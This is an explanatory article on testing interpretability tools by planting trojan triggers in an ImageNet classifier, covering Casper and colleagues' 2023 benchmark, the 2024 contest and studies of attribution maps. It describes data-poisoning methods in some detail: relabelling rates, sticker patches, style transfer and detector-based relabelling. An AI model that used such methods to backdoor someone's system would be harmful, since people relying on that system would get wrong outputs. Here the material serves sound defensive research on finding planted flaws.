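# Testing whether interpretability tools help people find trojan triggers in image classifiers

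## Why researchers plant bugs to test interpretability tools

Interpretability tools show people what a neural network has learned. Researchers can test such a tool by planting a known bug in a network and seeing whether the tool helps people find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with a network that labels photographs. They trained it so that it would tend to label a photograph "cicada", an insect, when it contained a fork. They then ran several interpretability tools on the network, showed the resulting pictures to people who knew nothing about the fork, and asked what the pictures looked like; anyone who answered "a fork" had found the bug.

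The network in this example is an image classifier. It takes the pixels of a picture, computes a score for each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers over many labelled examples until its answers mostly agree with the labels, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. The examples came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, including cicada, bullfrog, wallet and ladle. Fork is not one of the classes, so the classifier has no output that stands for a fork, even when a fork in the picture changes the output.

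A trojan, or backdoor, is a bug that somebody deliberately trains into a model so that it gives a chosen wrong output when a certain feature is present. That feature is called the trigger (here the fork), and the wrong label is the target class (here cicada). The terms come from computer security, where the worry is that an attacker with access to the training data could put a weakness into somebody else's system, usually by altering a small share of the examples. A trojan doesn't have to work every time. When Casper and colleagues tested theirs on photographs they had kept out of training, the classifier labelled 30.8% of the ones with forks as cicadas. That is still a very strong association, since there are 1,000 possible labels and forks have no sensible connection to cicadas.

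### Two ways of looking for the fork

Feature attribution, also called saliency, takes an image the user already has and maps the pixels that influenced the classifier's answer. If a fork on a dinner table causes the classifier to label the photograph "cicada", a working attribution method highlights the fork.

In feature synthesis, the user names an output class, and the method constructs new images, or small patches to paste into images, that raise the classifier's score for that class. It typically starts with random pixels, or with the internal settings of an image generator, and changes them gradually as the score goes up. If a trojan makes the classifier label images containing a fork as "cicada", synthesizing images for "cicada" can produce shapes with tines and a handle, even if the user has no photograph of a fork.

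Attribution is an odd way to look for unknown bugs, because the user must already have an image that exhibits one. Stephen Casper, the lead researcher on the 2023 work, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that if anyone can debug with these methods, "it's because you already have data that exhibits the bugs". An engineer who has an image of a dinner table that the classifier labelled "cicada" could learn a good deal just by looking at it. In his MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Casper therefore separates a permissive version of the test, in which the user has images containing the trigger, from a stringent version, in which the user does not.

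### What a test set misses

Researchers usually check a classifier by counting its errors on a test set of labelled photographs kept out of training. Some trojans cause no errors on those photographs. Another trigger that Casper and colleagues planted was a smiley-face sticker, which made the classifier label any photograph a "bullfrog". Ordinary photographs don't carry that sticker, so a classifier could label every one of them correctly and still contain the trojan. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the general point that nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system may fail, and they count this among the reasons for wanting explanations.

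The fork trojan is a less clear case because forks do appear in ordinary photographs. The test results therefore contain evidence of it, but that evidence barely affects overall accuracy. To plant the trojan, the researchers relabelled about one in every 1,500 training photographs. If forks are equally common among ImageNet's 50,000 held-out photographs, about 33 of those contain one, and the classifier labels about ten of them "cicada". Those errors lower accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But someone looking through all the photographs labelled "cicada" might well notice them, because the held-out set has only fifty real cicadas.

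Casper and colleagues concede that when the user already has a dataset, inspecting it by hand may reveal bugs of this sort as well as an interpretability tool does, or better. Their case for synthesis rests on bugs like the sticker, which users can't find by looking through the available photographs.

### Natural bugs come without an answer key

Classifiers also learn strange associations that nobody planted. In the Filan interview, Casper gives the example of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which will come to associate tennis balls with dogs. An engineer who doesn't know this might run a synthesis tool on the output for a dog breed and get pictures full of fuzzy yellow-green discs. She could reasonably guess that they are tennis balls, but the guess sounds good because of what she knows about dogs, and she has learned very little so far about the classifier. The discs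 could also be patches of lawn or an artifact of the tool.

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works and concluded that researchers in the field constantly mistake hypotheses of this kind for conclusions. If a synthesised image of what excites a neuron looks like some object, the resemblance is poor evidence that the neuron detects that object. Räuker and colleagues note that very plausible explanations often fail simple sanity checks.

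The engineer can test her guess by pasting tennis balls into photographs of sofas and seeing whether the label changes to a dog. But this test doesn't show her what the tool missed. If the tool's pictures had looked like coloured noise, there might have been no bug to show, or the tool might have failed to show one. Without knowing how many bugs there are, she can't work out what fraction of them the tool finds. Comparing two tools is also hard, because if one suggests tennis balls and the other suggests grass, both could be right.

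Researchers who plant a bug know that the trigger is there, so they can count a blank or misleading picture as a failure. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest in which entrants tried new tools on the trojaned classifier from the 2023 work. The contest used trojans because the organisers know the triggers and can therefore tell whether an interpretation is causally correct, meaning that it names a feature that produces the output. The paper describes the exercise as only "a basic sanity check", since real bugs may not all be like trojans.

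Planting a fixed list of bugs also makes it much harder for developers to present only their best results, because every tool is tested on the same twelve triggers. Räuker and colleagues complain that interpretability papers tend to show the handful of cases in which a method worked very well.

### Why finding bugs is the thing to measure

Planting a bug lets researchers test explanations against a known answer, but they could instead ask people which of two explanations is clearer, or measure how simple an explanation is. The case against relying only on these methods goes back to 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised how researchers were evaluating interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then optimised within that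 class. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that both habits relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it", which gives no way to compare one method with another.

Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who use it often want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that a system does not discriminate. Interpretation is only one possible means to such goals, so she advised discussing the goals directly wherever possible. If the goal is finding bugs, researchers should measure whether people find them. By the same argument, anything else that helps people find the bugs, including the folder of supposed cicadas, serves the goal equally well.

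Räuker and colleagues reach a similar position from an engineering perspective. They give the least credit to a tool that only suggests a description of part of a network. They give more if the description leads to a prediction that holds up, such as that a supposed fork neuron responds more strongly to pictures with forks than to pictures without. They most want evidence that a tool helps people do something useful with a model. One practical test they propose is whether the tool helps a person find flaws that an adversary has implanted.

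The people in such a test need not be engineers. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation: those in which specialists do their real work (such as doctors making diagnoses), those in which lay people do a simplified version of it, and those without people, which use a formal stand-in for quality such as a model's sparsity. Asking members of the public to recognise a trigger in pictures is the second kind, and it is cheap enough to run with hundreds of participants. But the simplified task has to keep the essence of the real one, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to ensure this as an open problem. A survey participant only looks at some pictures and picks an answer, while an engineer hunting a bug can spend hours on it and test guesses on the classifier.

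Other tasks also have checkable answers. Filan suggested to Casper that a tool could be used to predict whether a language model will be able to solve mathematics problems, to predict how well a network will do on data it has never seen, or to rebuild the network by hand in a smaller form. Casper thought that these could make good benchmarks too, probably for other kinds of tools. He preferred trojans for three reasons. The correct answer is known and easy to compare with what the tool produced. Trojans are also convenient, because a researcher can make nearly anything the trigger and can choose something distinctive enough to recognise later. Finally, finding trojans is close to something engineers already have to do, which is notice when a network has picked up a spurious association from its training data.

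In support of the last reason, Casper said that many tools exist for visualising which features make a vision network give a certain output, while few well-studied tools exist for telling whether a network will be good at mathematics. This explains the choice, but it is a weaker reason than the other two because it shows only that the task suits the tools researchers have, not that it is the task engineers most need help with. Casper acknowledged that convenience had played a large part.

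### The evaluation step by step

The 2023 benchmark used 12 trojans of three kinds and surveyed 1,000 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Researchers also hide triggers in other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a competition, held from May to August 2025, in which entrants had to reconstruct the triggers in 45 models that forecast time series. A full evaluation with an image classifier and human judges has six steps.

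1. Plant the trojan. Researchers choose a trigger and a target class and train the classifier to connect them.
2. Verify that it took hold. They present the trigger in photographs kept out of training and count how often the classifier gives the target class. If it hardly ever does, a tool that shows no fork may be giving a perfectly accurate picture.
3. Run the tool. A synthesis method gets the classifier and the target class, but not the trigger. In the 2023 benchmark each method made 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that came out best by the method's own measure.
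4. Question people. Participants look at the ten pictures and say which of eight possible triggers they resemble.
5. Score the answers. The researchers work out the share of participants who picked the true trigger and compare it with 12.5%, the share that uniform random guessing would get right.
6. Check against the classifier. Somebody puts the feature that people named into fresh photographs and sees whether the label changes to the target class.

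The second step establishes that forks make the classifier output "cicada". The sixth tests the features people name, which matters when they name something other than the planted trigger. The classifier still has any natural weaknesses it had before the tampering, and some of these may involve the same target class. If the pictures reminded people of pine cones, and pasting pine cones into photographs did make the classifier output "cicada", their answer would be true of the classifier but wrong by the answer key. For a bug that nobody planted, there is no answer key, so the only way to score a guess is to test the feature on the classifier.

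## Choosing the triggers and planting them in the classifier

Casper and colleagues started with a working classifier, a ResNet50, which is a common type of image network with 50 layers. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a copy of ImageNet in which they had altered or relabelled a small share of the photographs. This kind of tampering is called data poisoning. The fine-tuning took two epochs, or passes through the whole training set. They planted all the trojans in this one network, including four extra ones that they kept secret for the later contest.

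They could instead have spread the triggers over many networks. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) trojaned 36 models with triggers designed around colour, shape, texture, location and size. This lets researchers test whether, for example, small triggers are harder to find than large ones. The twelve triggers in the 2023 benchmark differ in many ways at once, so if people find one sticker more easily than another, nobody can tell which property made the difference. All twelve also depend on a single training run, so a quirk of that run could affect every result. On the other hand, making one network takes less work, and a network with several bugs is probably closer to what an engineer has to deal with.

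### Triggers that people can name

Casper and colleagues chose everyday objects and textures as triggers because members of the public would recognise them easily. This excludes the triggers that worry security researchers most, which are too small or faint for a person to notice. A faint pattern spread across the image can work well as a trigger, but a survey participant could not say what it shows.

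Casper told Filan that the restriction was convenient but not crucial. To test tools on imperceptible triggers, researchers would need an automatic way to compare the recovered pattern with the planted one, which he thought would be challenging but worth doing. He also thought the triggers were somewhat unrealistic. A photograph with a cartoon sticker on it, or one repainted in the texture of jellybeans, is quite different from the natural features that are likely to cause problems and from what an attacker would want to use.

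The restriction may exclude some natural bugs as well as attacks. In the same interview, Casper described a 2019 experiment in which researchers changed images very slightly so that a network mistook them for a different class, then labelled them as that class. Nearly all of these images looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on them still did meaningfully well on ordinary images, so it must have learned something useful from patterns that people can't see. A natural bug could depend on such a pattern, and a benchmark of forks and smileys doesn't test whether a tool would find it.

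For each trigger, the researchers drew the target class at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This kept them from choosing pairs they expected to work and made it unlikely that the trigger and target were related. Any network trained on ImageNet will associate forks with food-related classes, so if a fork trigger had been given one of those as its target, a fork produced by a tool might only have reflected that ordinary association.

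Even so, the draw paired apples with buckets, and people do photograph buckets full of apples. A clean classifier may therefore already have some tendency to label pictures of apples "bucket". Measuring the success rate on the classifier before the tampering would show whether it does, but the published table gives rates only for the trojaned classifier.

### Making the poisoned images

For the patch trojans, the researchers pasted a 64 by 64 pixel sticker onto 224 by 224 pixel photographs, covering about 8% of each, and changed the label to the target class. They put the sticker in a random place each time, shifted its colours at random (colour jitter) and added a little random noise to its pixels. If a smiley sticker had always been in the top left corner in the same yellow, the classifier could have learned to respond to a few pixel values there without learning to recognise a smiley.

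They also blurred the sticker's edges so that the network would not simply learn to detect sharp borders. The classifier could have come to rely on borders as part of the trigger, although borders alone couldn't distinguish "bullfrog" from "albatross", since the four stickers had four different targets.

For the style trojans, the researchers altered the whole image. Style transfer is meant to repaint a photograph in the colours and textures of a reference image, such as a heap of jellybeans, while keeping the photograph's shapes. It uses another neural network to measure those textures and shapes. According to Casper, the style sometimes wipes out much of what was recognisable in the photograph and sometimes barely changes it. The researchers tuned the procedure to work reasonably well on average.

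This unevenness matters for the jellybean trojan. According to the answer key, that trojan should make the classifier label a piggy bank "ruler" if the picture has the jellybean style. But a training image that hardly changed shows an ordinary piggy bank with the label "ruler", and one in which the piggy bank has disappeared shows only jellybean texture with that label.

For the natural feature trojans, the researchers changed only the labels of training photographs. They ran an object detector, a network that finds particular kinds of object in pictures, over the photographs and relabelled the ones in which it found the trigger object, which was a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, depending on the trojan. Casper expected the results for these trojans to be the most relevant to practical debugging, because they closely imitate the way a classifier picks up a bias in its data. The researchers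 used only objects that are not ImageNet classes, so that the relabelled photographs would not compete with a whole class of correctly labelled ones. The apple only partly meets this condition, because ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples.

Casper acknowledged that the detector was far from perfect, and the researchers' choice of threshold may have caused a further problem. They adjusted the threshold, the confidence score required to report an object, until the detector picked out roughly one photograph in 1,500 for each trigger. This fixed the number of relabeled photographs regardless of how many contained forks. If forks are more common than that, the remaining fork photographs kept their ordinary labels and trained the classifier against the association the researchers were trying to plant. The photographs relabeled "cicada" were those that scored highest, probably with large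 forks in plain view, and forks usually lie next to plates and food. The classifier may therefore have learned something closer to "a laid table with a big fork on it" than to "fork".

### Triggers that work on only one class

Smiley stickers and forks are meant to work in any photograph, and Casper and colleagues call such trojans universal. Half of the patch and style trojans are meant to work only in photographs of one class, called the source class. For example, the green star should make the classifier answer "orangutan" only when it appears on a photograph of a wallet. The researchers included this type because some failures of real networks come from an unusual combination of features that cause no trouble separately.

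To plant such a trojan, the researchers added a star to photographs of wallets and relabelled them "orangutan". For each relabelled wallet, they also added the star to a photograph from another class and kept its label, so a teapot with a star was still labelled "teapot". These extra photographs ensured that only the star and the wallet together predicted "orangutan". Without them, the star alone would have predicted the label perfectly, and the classifier could have learned to ignore the wallet.

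The published success rates for these trojans were measured only on images from the source class. They don't include how often a star on a teapot also produces "orangutan", so we can't tell from them whether the balancing worked. If it failed, that would have little effect on a survey that asks people to recognise a star, because the star would still be the right answer. It would matter more for a tool meant to identify the source class.

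### How many photographs it took

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs. Casper and colleagues state that they poisoned one in 1,500 of them for each natural-feature trojan, so they relabeled about 850 photographs containing forks as cicadas and another 850 containing apples as buckets. For patches and styles, they write only that they poisoned one image in every 3,000. Each sticker went onto about 430 photographs if that was the rate for each trojan, or about 110 if the four stickers shared it.

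The wording is harder to interpret for the single-class trojans. An average class has about 1,280 training photographs, and one in 3,000 of those is less than one photograph, so the rate can't refer to the source class alone. If the green star was put on 430 wallets, a third of the wallets in the training set were relabelled as orangutans. On the other reading, it was about one in twelve. Anyone repeating the procedure would have to choose between these readings, and might get a trojan of a different strength.

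Although these numbers are tiny compared with the whole training set, they are large compared with the target class. If 850 photographs with forks join about 1,280 genuine cicada photographs, 40% of the photographs labelled "cicada" contain forks. With 430 smileys, a quarter of the "bullfrog" photographs contain the sticker. This probably explains how two epochs could be enough. It also fits the general observation, cited by Casper and colleagues, that networks tend to learn trojans as particularly strong associations.

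### How well the classifier learned the triggers

The table lists the trigger success rate for each of the twelve disclosed trojans. This rate is the share of held-out photographs with the trigger that the classifier labelled as the target class.

| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Target class | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any photograph | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any photograph | Albatross | 93.3% |
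| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any photograph | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any photograph | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |
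| Apple | Natural feature | Any photograph | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any photograph | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any photograph | Spoonbill (a wading bird) | 42.8% |

Patches and styles succeed on 82% to 100% of photographs, and natural features on 31% to 43%. The natural features did worse even though the researchers relabelled at least twice as many photographs for each of them, so a shortage of poisoned examples can't be the whole explanation. Karra (2020) similarly found that whether a trojan took hold in classifiers of handwritten digits depended on the nature of the trigger and the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each adjustment), as well as the share of poisoned data. Casper attributes the low rates to detector errors and to the fact that natural objects vary in type, shape, orientation and position, whereas a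 sticker looks almost the same every time.

Some of these percentages are based on very few photographs. The held-out set has 50 photographs per class, and the rates for the four single-class trojans are all consistent with that number (49 of 50 wallets, for instance, or 41 of 50 ladles). The 30.8% rate for forks may come from only about 33 photographs, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 47%. The order of the four natural features in the table therefore means very little, but the gap between them and the stickers is far too large to be due to chance.

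The published rates are also lower than those the researchers first announced. An early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), reported that every patch and style trojan worked on at least 85% of images, and that all but one of the natural features worked on at least 50%. It also reported that overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, while the final version reports a drop of 2.9 points on clean held-out photographs. A retrained network or a different way of measuring could explain the change. The later figures are safer to use, because Casper and colleagues repeated the same success rates in their report on the 2024 contest.

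A loss of 2.9 points means about 1,450 more errors on 50,000 photographs, and the triggers can explain few of them. Clean photographs contain no planted stickers or styles, and the eight natural feature trojans, counting the secret ones, would probably cause fewer than a hundred errors in total. The other errors must have come from side effects of the relabelling or from the extra training, which can make a finished network slightly worse. Fine-tuning a second copy for two epochs on unpoisoned data would separate these causes. The trojaned classifier therefore differs from the original in more than its planted associations, and a tool that compares it with a clean classifier will detect some of the other differences.

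### What a low success rate does to the test

When nobody sees a fork in a tool's pictures for "cicada", the tool may have failed, or the classifier may respond to something narrower than forks in general. The classifier answers "cicada" for only about a third of the photographs with forks, so it may be responding to, for example, a large fork beside a plate, and the tool's pictures may have shown the plate.

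However, a synthesis tool can search for whatever sort of fork raises the score for "cicada" most, including forks that don't appear in photographs, so it should still be possible to find a trigger that works on only a third of photographs. Failing to find the fork is weaker evidence against a tool than failing to find the smiley, but it is still evidence. A weak trigger can't explain a failure on the style trojans. The classifier labels every held-out photograph with the elephant skin style as "ice cream", so a tool whose pictures contain no hint of that texture has missed a very strong effect.

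The gap also makes it harder to compare the kinds of trojan. If people recognise stickers more often than forks, stickers may be easier to draw, or the classifier may have learned them better. Researchers could reduce this problem by varying the amount of poisoning until all the triggers had similar success rates, though the number of suitable photographs would limit this for natural features.

Detector errors can also make a trojan look weaker than it is. The researchers presumably used the same detector to pick the held-out photographs with forks. If 30% of those contained no fork, and the classifier didn't call any of these cicadas, the trojan's success rate on photographs with real forks would be 44% instead of 30.8%. The 30% is an illustration, since the detector's actual error rate is unpublished. Someone could estimate it in an afternoon by checking a few hundred of the relabelled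 photographs.

Even a rate close to 100% confirms only that the researchers' procedure for adding the trigger causes the target label. The held-out images went through the same style transfer as the training images, with the same reference picture, so the rate can't show whether the classifier responds to jellybeans specifically or to any pattern of small bright blobs, such as coloured beads.

### Checking the poisoned images

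Filan wanted to look at the poisoned images to see how "jelly-beanish" they were, but he couldn't find them or the code that made them. Casper explained that he and his colleagues were withholding the code because of the coming contest. They could easily have removed the stickers and reference pictures from it, but the name of the object detector would have helped entrants guess which objects the secret triggers might be. He offered to send the code privately to anyone who agreed not to compete, and said he would try to publish a set of example images.

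That reason no longer applies. The contest ended on 22 March 2024, and the organisers revealed the secret triggers in their report the following month. It is unclear whether they have since released the code. The contest's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, links to a public repository but doesn't mention the poisoning code. Contest entrants worked with the trojaned classifier, and anyone with a copy can paste forks into new photographs and count how many it classifies as cicadas. But measuring how many of the relabelled photographs really contained a fork would require the original images, or the code and the detector that selected them.

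## Testing tools that mark the pixels a classifier relied on

Marking a trigger in a picture is easier than finding one without a picture. When the classifier labels a teapot with a smiley sticker "bullfrog", an attribution tool only has to mark the sticker. Casper and colleagues used this test to compare attribution with synthesis. The test needs no survey, because a program can compare the tool's map with the pixels the researchers pasted in.

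### How the tools produce a map

Many attribution methods use gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score for "bullfrog" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels. The simplest method, usually called Saliency, marks the pixels with large gradients, whether positive or negative.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the smiley sticker has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making one yellow pixel a little brighter may change almost nothing, even though the sticker caused the answer. Integrated Gradients tries to avoid this problem by adding up the gradients at many steps between a blank image and the real one. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity in one of the network's last layers, which gives a coarse map.

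Perturbation methods change part of the picture and run the classifier again. Occlusion is the easiest to follow. Suppose the classifier gives "bullfrog" a probability of 0.96 for the teapot photograph, which is 224 pixels on each side. The tool covers a 32 by 32 pixel square in the top left corner with grey and records the new probability. It then moves the square 16 pixels at a time until it has covered the whole picture, which takes 13 positions in each of 13 rows, or 169 runs. Covering the spout might leave the probability at 0.96, while covering the middle of the smiley might lower it to 0.30, a drop of 0.66. Each pixel's value on the map is the average drop over all the squares that covered it.

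If the square is much smaller than the sticker, the classifier may still recognise what remains, and the probability hardly changes; if it is much larger, the map also marks a lot of the teapot. Two stickers in one picture would also cause trouble, because covering either one leaves the other in place. Casper and colleagues likewise say that occlusion has difficulty with small features, large features and sets of features.

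LIME, another perturbation method, hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each region contributed. Perturbation methods take time because they rerun the classifier repeatedly. When Lin and colleagues timed seven methods, the slowest, feature ablation, took more than 75 seconds per picture on one network.

### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods from Captum, a free software library, on 100 photographs with stickers. They used two networks with the same patch trojans, the ResNet50 and an older design called VGG19. According to the paper, ten of the methods use gradients and six use perturbation, though it names only nine of the gradient methods. For each photograph, the researchers made a correct map, with 1 for every pixel under the sticker and 0 elsewhere, and calculated its pixel-by-pixel Pearson correlation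 with the method's map. A perfect match scores 1, and a map unrelated to the sticker scores about 0.

An edge detector, a simple filter that draws the outlines in a photograph, served as a baseline in the same test. The filter does not use the classifier, so its map would be identical for a classifier without a trojan. If a tool scores no higher than the edge detector, the test provides no evidence that the tool's map contains information about the classifier.

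Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Saliency, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat it modestly on average, and the other ten methods did not. Five of the six methods that beat the edge detector work by perturbing the image, although such methods made up well under half of the 16 tested. This makes some sense for a trojan, since covering the sticker removes the cause of the wrong answer and the tool can measure the effect directly.

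Later work supports using a filter as the baseline. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tests heatmaps for classifiers that spot AI-generated pictures, argues that researchers should compare maps with the best trivial alternative rather than a random map. Almost anything that responds to the contents of a photograph can beat random noise.

### What the correlation rewards

A 64 by 64 sticker covers 8.2% of the picture. For a map that marks some pixels and leaves the others blank, the correlation is (o − pm) / √(p(1 − p)m(1 − m)), where p is the share of the picture under the sticker, m is the share that the map marks, and o is the share where the two overlap. Here are the correlations for some hypothetical maps.

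| What the map marks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole sticker and nothing else | 1.00 |
| Half the sticker and nothing else | 0.69 |
| The whole sticker and an equal area elsewhere | 0.67 |
| A quarter of the sticker's pixels, spread evenly over it | 0.48 |
| One 16 by 16 spot inside the sticker | 0.24 |
| An area as large as the sticker, in the wrong place | −0.09 |

The second and third maps score almost the same, but they would affect a user differently. Marking only half the smiley shows the user where to look, while marking the smiley and an equal area of teapot leaves two candidates. The small spot scores only 0.24, although it marks only the right object. So a map with a low correlation could still help a person.

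Negative values in the maps, which ran from −1 to 1 in the 2023 test, cause a further problem. Inside the smiley, some pixels may have positive gradients and others negative ones. Both kinds matter to the classifier's answer, but they partly cancel in a pixel-wise correlation. Saliency, which conventionally ignores the sign, was the only gradient method that beat the edge detector on average. That may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check by taking absolute values for every method. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a map uses absolute values noticeably changes which regions it highlights.

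The early version of the 2023 paper used a different score, the average difference between the map and the correct answer. By that measure, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but nearly all of them did worse than a blank map. A blank map is wrong only on the 8.2% of pixels under the sticker, so it is hard for a tool to beat if the tool's map even faintly marks the rest of the picture. Only occlusion did well by both measures. Its first place is therefore fairly secure within this experiment, but how well the other 15 methods appear to work depends a good deal on the scoring.

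### An earlier test in which occlusion did badly

Lin and colleagues had already included occlusion among their seven methods when Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier test of it on a debugging task. Lin's results are much less favourable to occlusion than Casper's.

The researchers used 36 models built on three network designs (VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet). Half of the models had a single target class, with a grey square of 20, 40 or 60 pixels as the trigger. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. For each of 100 test pictures, the researchers reduced the tool's map to one rectangle around its most prominent region. They measured the rectangle's overlap with the true trigger as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They also pasted the original photograph's pixels back into the rectangle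 and checked whether the classifier returned to the correct label, a measure they call the recovering rate.

Occlusion had the best overlap of all seven methods, at 0.68, on ResNet50 with a 20-pixel square placed at random. With a randomly placed 60-pixel square, its overlap fell to 0.11, the worst of the seven, and restoring the pixels in its rectangle corrected the classification of only 15% of the pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a sharper gradient map, had an overlap of 0.65 and corrected 87%. The larger square is nearly the same size as the stickers in the 2023 test, where occlusion came first and Guided Grad-CAM did no better than an edge detector.

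Differences between the two studies could explain the reversal. Lin and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that others might work better; a small covering square would do badly on a large trigger. Casper and colleagues don't give the size of their square in describing their test. The rectangle could also be responsible, because a single stray blob far from the trigger would stretch the rectangle across the picture but lower a pixel-wise correlation only slightly. Computing both scores on the same maps would help separate these explanations.

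Lin and colleagues single out LIME as the method that could uncover the entire trigger. It had the best recovering rate on 14 of the 18 models with several targets. But a rectangle around the whole picture would restore every label, so the recovering rate must be considered alongside the overlap between the rectangle and the trigger. On ResNet50, with differently shaped triggers in the corner, LIME corrected 100% of the pictures with an overlap of only 0.17. Either its rectangle was far larger than the trigger, or restoring a small piece of the picture under the trigger was enough to disable it.

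Yang and colleagues object that the design cannot guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. Their own benchmark replaces individual pixels and counts how many of the trigger's pixels are among those the map ranks highest. This avoids the problem of the stretched rectangle. However, they left out occlusion and LIME because they consider perturbation methods unreliable and slow, so their benchmark can't settle the disagreement about occlusion.

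### Maps that mark whatever stands out

A tool might mark a smiley sticker just because it is conspicuous, even if the classifier had never learned anything about smileys. To check for this, researchers need to run the tool on the same picture with a second classifier that was not trained to use the sticker. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Feature salience*, using a translucent watermark and photographs of cats and dogs.

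They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the label. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version came to rely on the watermark. Their ability to separate cats from dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark no longer went with dogs.

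Five attribution methods marked the watermark in all three cases, including for networks that had never seen one in training. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the label during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge filter. When the researchers changed the coding so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, the methods gave the watermark much less importance.

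This fits the 2023 result well. The five methods were Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the neurons in each layer. Casper and colleagues tested all four families, and none beat the edge detector on average. But the watermark only made "dog" more likely, whereas the smiley nearly always determines the classifier's answer, so a trojan gives a tool a stronger effect to find.

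Clark and colleagues did not test occlusion, which should be less prone to this error. A clean classifier gives "bullfrog" a probability near zero for a teapot with or without a smiley sticker, so covering the sticker should barely change that probability, and the map should be nearly flat. Casper and colleagues could have checked this by running the tools on the original ResNet50 with the same stickered photographs, but they don't report doing so.

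Other evidence suggests that some maps depend on what the network learned. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes horse and zebra classifiers trained with different proportions of watermarked pictures. The researchers divided pictures into 12 kinds of segment and averaged LRP maps over many pictures. At a watermarking level of 25%, the watermark ranked about 2.3 on average, although the watermark shortcut changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At higher levels, the rank improved slowly to 1.5, while the change in accuracy grew to 50%. All the pictures in the final comparison had watermarks, so the training must have caused the change in rank.

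The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a very high success rate on a simpler test, in which a classifier learned to rely on a 5 by 5 pixel marker in one corner. The highest point of the map fell on the marker in 96% of marked pictures for Saliency and 100% for Grad-CAM. In pictures without the marker, the highest point still fell on that corner 56% of the time for Saliency and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, since the classifier still relies on that corner when the marker is missing. This is fair, because the marker's absence is also evidence about the label. But a user who saw only the unmarked pictures would learn that the classifier relies on that corner without learning what pattern it detects there.

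Some methods fail a more basic check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed, so a user can't use them to see what the last layers, which connect features to labels, have learned.

### What people do with the maps

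Adebayo and colleagues also planted a bug that has no compact trigger. They put every bird in their training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network labelled 97% of empty backgrounds to match, with sky as "bird" and bamboo forest as "dog". They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct answer, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. The first version marked the whole background evenly. The second weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background alone.

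Against the second version of the answer, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the researchers concluded that attribution can reveal this bug. But VarGrad, which had the highest of those scores, scored only 0.075 against the first version. The second version is partly made from the method's own output, so a method scores higher when it is consistent with itself.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the product. For a sound classifier, the median ratings were 4 with Gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median fell to 2 with Gradient and SmoothGrad but stayed at 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants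 noticed that the maps did not mark the part they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier.

Participants rejected classifiers with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may hold only for tasks where people can check the labels themselves.
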